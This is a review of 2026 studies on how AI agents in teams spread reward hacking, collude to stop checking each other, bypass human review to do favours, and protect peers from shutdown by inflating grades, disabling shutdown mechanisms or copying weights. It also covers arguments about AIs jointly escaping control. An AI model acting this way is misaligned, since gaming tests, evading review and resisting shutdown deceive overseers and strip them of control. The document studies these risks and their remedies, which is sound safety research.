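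Critics reply that very capable AIs would share an interest in escaping human control even if they wanted different things afterwards. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the world at 1 and staying under human control at 0. If they overthrow their overseers together and each then has an even chance of taking control, each gets an expected value of 0.5, so both gain by joining forces. Their different goals would prevent this only if each AI disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own, which would reduce the gamble's expected value to 0.

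Limits on communication might not stop such AIs either. If they could predict each other well enough, they might cooperate without communicating, much as programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a game played only once.

Drexler answers that the argument doesn't depend on the systems having limited intelligence, only on conditions that are natural to implement. This leaves open whether developers will implement them. Many current agent teams consist of copies of one model that share a chat or a record of their work. Drexler's argument requires only that some designs be safe, so experiments on such teams can't refute it, but they can show what happens when a design makes collusion easy.

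### Cheating that spreads through a team

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how it spreads, using 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code couldn't pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. To stay honest, an agent had to flag the problem or hand in working code and accept one failed test.

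When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In that experiment, the cheats came from live teammates, so Vaid didn't control which agents saw one. In another experiment, Vaid planted the record. Adding a single accepted cheat to it raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. This is strong evidence that seeing the cheat caused more cheating.

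The peers in these experiments mostly influenced other agents by example. They could sometimes discourage cheating, but Vaid had to arrange for them to do so. When an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 out of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

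These warnings worked much less well once the automatic check had accepted the cheat: 82 per cent of warned agents then cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted or rejected. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but couldn't stop it. An honest peer may have little influence if a system built by people has already accepted the cheating.

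Much of this cheating may have had a cause other than loyalty to teammates. Telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat on their own. They may have taken acceptance as a sign that the operator would tolerate the cheat, despite the written rule. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

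Permission can't be the whole explanation, though, because many agents also copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat too. These agents had seen a working method in the record for passing a test that honest code always failed.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Neighbours influenced each other, so this gap alone doesn't show who influenced whom. But the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and reached only 12 per cent when they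 posted warnings.

The spread also depended on the problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, by contrast, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those that hadn't.

One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. But Vaid cites Hu and colleagues' finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so not every Claude model is resistant. About 80 per cent of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures mostly reflect that model's behaviour.

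### Which models report a peer

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested whether agents would report a faulty test and whether they would report a colleague, which is harder. They used 420 teams, each with three copies of one model. The agents again had coding tasks that they couldn't finish honestly. The researchers randomly assigned each team a scripted fourth teammate that either confessed to cheating and claimed that "Everyone does it", said it had left the faulty test failing and had explained why, or stayed silent.

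| Model | Cheated: silent peer | Cheated: honest peer | Cheated: cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The honest peer shows that an example can discourage cheating as well as encourage it, although it clearly changed the behaviour of only one model. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written the cheat into their code before the peer posted anything, and none of them read its message. This is one reason the effects were smaller than in Vaid's experiments. Another may be that the peer described its cheat without showing any code.

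Agents that cheated after the confession were also more likely to call cheating normal (13.7 per cent, against 3.4 per cent with a silent peer). Some described it as "the team norm". They had apparently inferred from one stranger's message that breaking the operator's rule was the norm.

In teams where a peer confessed to cheating, the two Claude models told the user about it in 108 of 120 final reports, while the other five models did so in 18 of 300. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the team chat made little difference. The reporting rate was 31 per cent with the notice and 29 per cent without it.

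The members of every team were equals, so parity can't explain why some models reported the peer and others didn't. The models that never cheated did most of the policing. This is a problem for Brin's plan to have AIs inform on each other, because informers would be scarcest where most AIs cheat. Reporting was also unusually easy in this experiment, because the peer had confessed and couldn't retaliate.

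### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Agents that check each other's work can also agree to stop checking. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents each inspected a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's verdict on it. The rules let an agent accept only if it had received the complete log of its partner's work. But the agents could exchange only messages too short to hold a complete log, so the rules required them to reject every time.

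The reward, however, favoured accepting a partner's work. An agent earned 10 points for correctly judging whether the work was right, and it usually was. Cahyono took this game from Shi, Zhang and Yang, who found collusion in 94 per cent of runs across ten models.

Cahyono waited until a pair had accepted each other's unverified work twice, saved its history, and resumed it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards. Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory, which left a fresh copy of the same model.

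| What changed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each breach costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Each breach costs 10 points, with a message naming it | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
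| Reward stops, both agents replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all, so the reward started the collusion. Once it had started, memory kept it going. Removing only part of the agents' memory failed to stop the collusion in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part.

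Replacing one partner with a newcomer provided some of the best evidence that a peer can act as a check. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, although its experienced partner still did so in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its decisions, depending on the model. With GPT-6 Luna and Gemini, the experienced agent also accepted unverified work less often than it had beside its old partner. Both agents ran on the same model, so the newcomer acted as a check because it had no shared past with its partner.

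This effect didn't last while the reward continued, because newcomers learned to accept too. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion formed again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. It returned fastest when the newcomer ran on DeepSeek, the model that accepted most readily. Collusion between price-fixing programs is easier to disrupt. Cahyono cites work showing that Q-learning sellers stop colluding when they meet a new rival.

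These results support Drexler's advice to limit memory more than his advice to use different systems. But using a different model is only one kind of diversity. Cahyono gave both agents the same role and reward, whereas Drexler would give a critic a reason to find fault.

The agents may also have been less disloyal to their overseers than the word "collusion" suggests. They faced a rule they couldn't satisfy, and accepting a convincing summary was a sensible way around it. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they evidently weren't covering for their partners' mistakes. Cahyono also considers the initial workaround reasonable and treats its persistence as the problem. The rates may overstate that persistence, because the experiment included only pairs that had begun to collude within ten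 rewarded rounds.

### Favours for nothing in return

Agents can also get around human rules without being rewarded for it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), two copies of a model worked on separate tasks in a shared set of files. One agent needed a change to a file that the other owned. Their instructions were to request such changes from a reviewer, which would approve only safe ones, but the reviewer then became unavailable.

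The owner had permission to edit its own file, so it could make the change without breaking any access control, but doing so bypassed the review. The owner gained no points by helping and never needed anything from the other agent, so it couldn't expect a favour in return.

Across four models, at least one owner did such a favour in 58.8 per cent of runs in small artificial projects and in 95 per cent of runs adapted from real software projects. Owners who didn't help usually did nothing, and they openly refused in only 1.4 and 3.9 per cent of tasks, respectively.

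Some favours hurt a team that had no agent present. Choudhury and colleagues built tasks in which the obvious change would break that team's service but a safe alternative also existed. Agents broke the service in 43.7 per cent of the favours they completed on these tasks. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did favours in about half of the runs but almost always found the safe alternative.

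The absent team was clearly an outsider, and neither fear nor the expectation of repayment can explain why the agents cooperated in a way that harmed it. They may have done so partly because models are trained to be helpful, although the experiment didn't test where the tendency came from. If so, agents may cooperate with each other where the theory of repeated games wouldn't predict it.

Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-6 Luna, which did favours on 86 per cent of tasks in the basic version:

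- Telling agents to send their requests only to the reviewer reduced favours to 61 per cent of tasks. Owners still saw the requests in the shared chat and acted on them without being asked.
- Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated the favours, although blocked agents then couldn't finish their work.
- Removing the shared chat reduced favours to 20 per cent, which fits Drexler's view that limited communication makes such cooperation harder.
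- Giving owners less than a third of the usual number of turns eliminated favours too. An explicit instruction to help brought them back to 87 per cent, so the owners had been able to help but had put their own work first.

In a version of the experiment where every task had a harmful option, showing agents which edits had broken other teams' services cut the share of favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent. The agents did slightly more favours than before, so the information reduced harm to the absent team without making the agents less cooperative with each other.

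### Protecting a peer from shutdown

In the most direct tests of loyalty between models, one AI has to do something that will get another shut down. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, a model had to grade a second model's work, which was bad enough that an honest grade would get the second model shut down. Nobody told the grader to protect its peer, but documents described how well the two had worked together.

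All eight models sometimes protected a peer by inflating its score, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. The models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often, so reciprocity can explain only part of the behaviour.

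Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused the tasks, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer should be able to appeal. An open refusal is much safer than a false grade because it leaves the decision with people. But people still couldn't rely on such a model to help shut down another one.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication, gives a reason to doubt that these results support the view that AIs will side with each other against humans. It found the same general pattern in five models, then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models tested this way showed no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI.

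The models may therefore be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, or they may be acting out a familiar story about a loyal colleague. The replication can't rule out a small preference for AIs, and its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Whatever the motive, the models still give their overseer a false grade.

More capable models won't necessarily protect their peers more. Across five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 2 to 397 billion parameters, the larger models tended to protect peers less, though the decline was uneven. Longer reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2.

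The mere presence of a peer may also make a model harder to shut down. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) compared models' decisions about their own shutdown with and without information about a peer. With that information, self-preservation attempts rose from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the paper describes three distinct patterns among the four models it tested, one of which was full compliance.

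### Equal agents with no unequal comparison

None of these experiments varied parity directly. Most teams consisted of copies of one model with the same tools, and the researchers changed what the agents saw, remembered or stood to gain. Many of these teams didn't enforce human rules, which is enough to reject the claim that equal strength alone makes AIs do so. But the results can't show that equality caused the rule-breaking. In an unequal group, a weaker agent might copy a stronger one even more readily, or fail to notice that the stronger one was cheating.

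Agents in unequal positions still often cooperated at an outsider's expense. The owner of a file had a power that the agent asking for help lacked, and a grader could decide whether its peer survived. Neither had anything to fear from the agent it helped. AIs can therefore work around human rules together without mutual deterrence, and removing parity wouldn't reliably stop them.

A fair test of matched and mismatched reviewers must measure whether they notice violations as well as whether they report them, since a weak reviewer might stay silent only because it missed the problem. If equally capable models from different developers reported each other more often than copies of the same model did, the danger would come from similarity, and people could keep the AIs equally strong while making them less alike.
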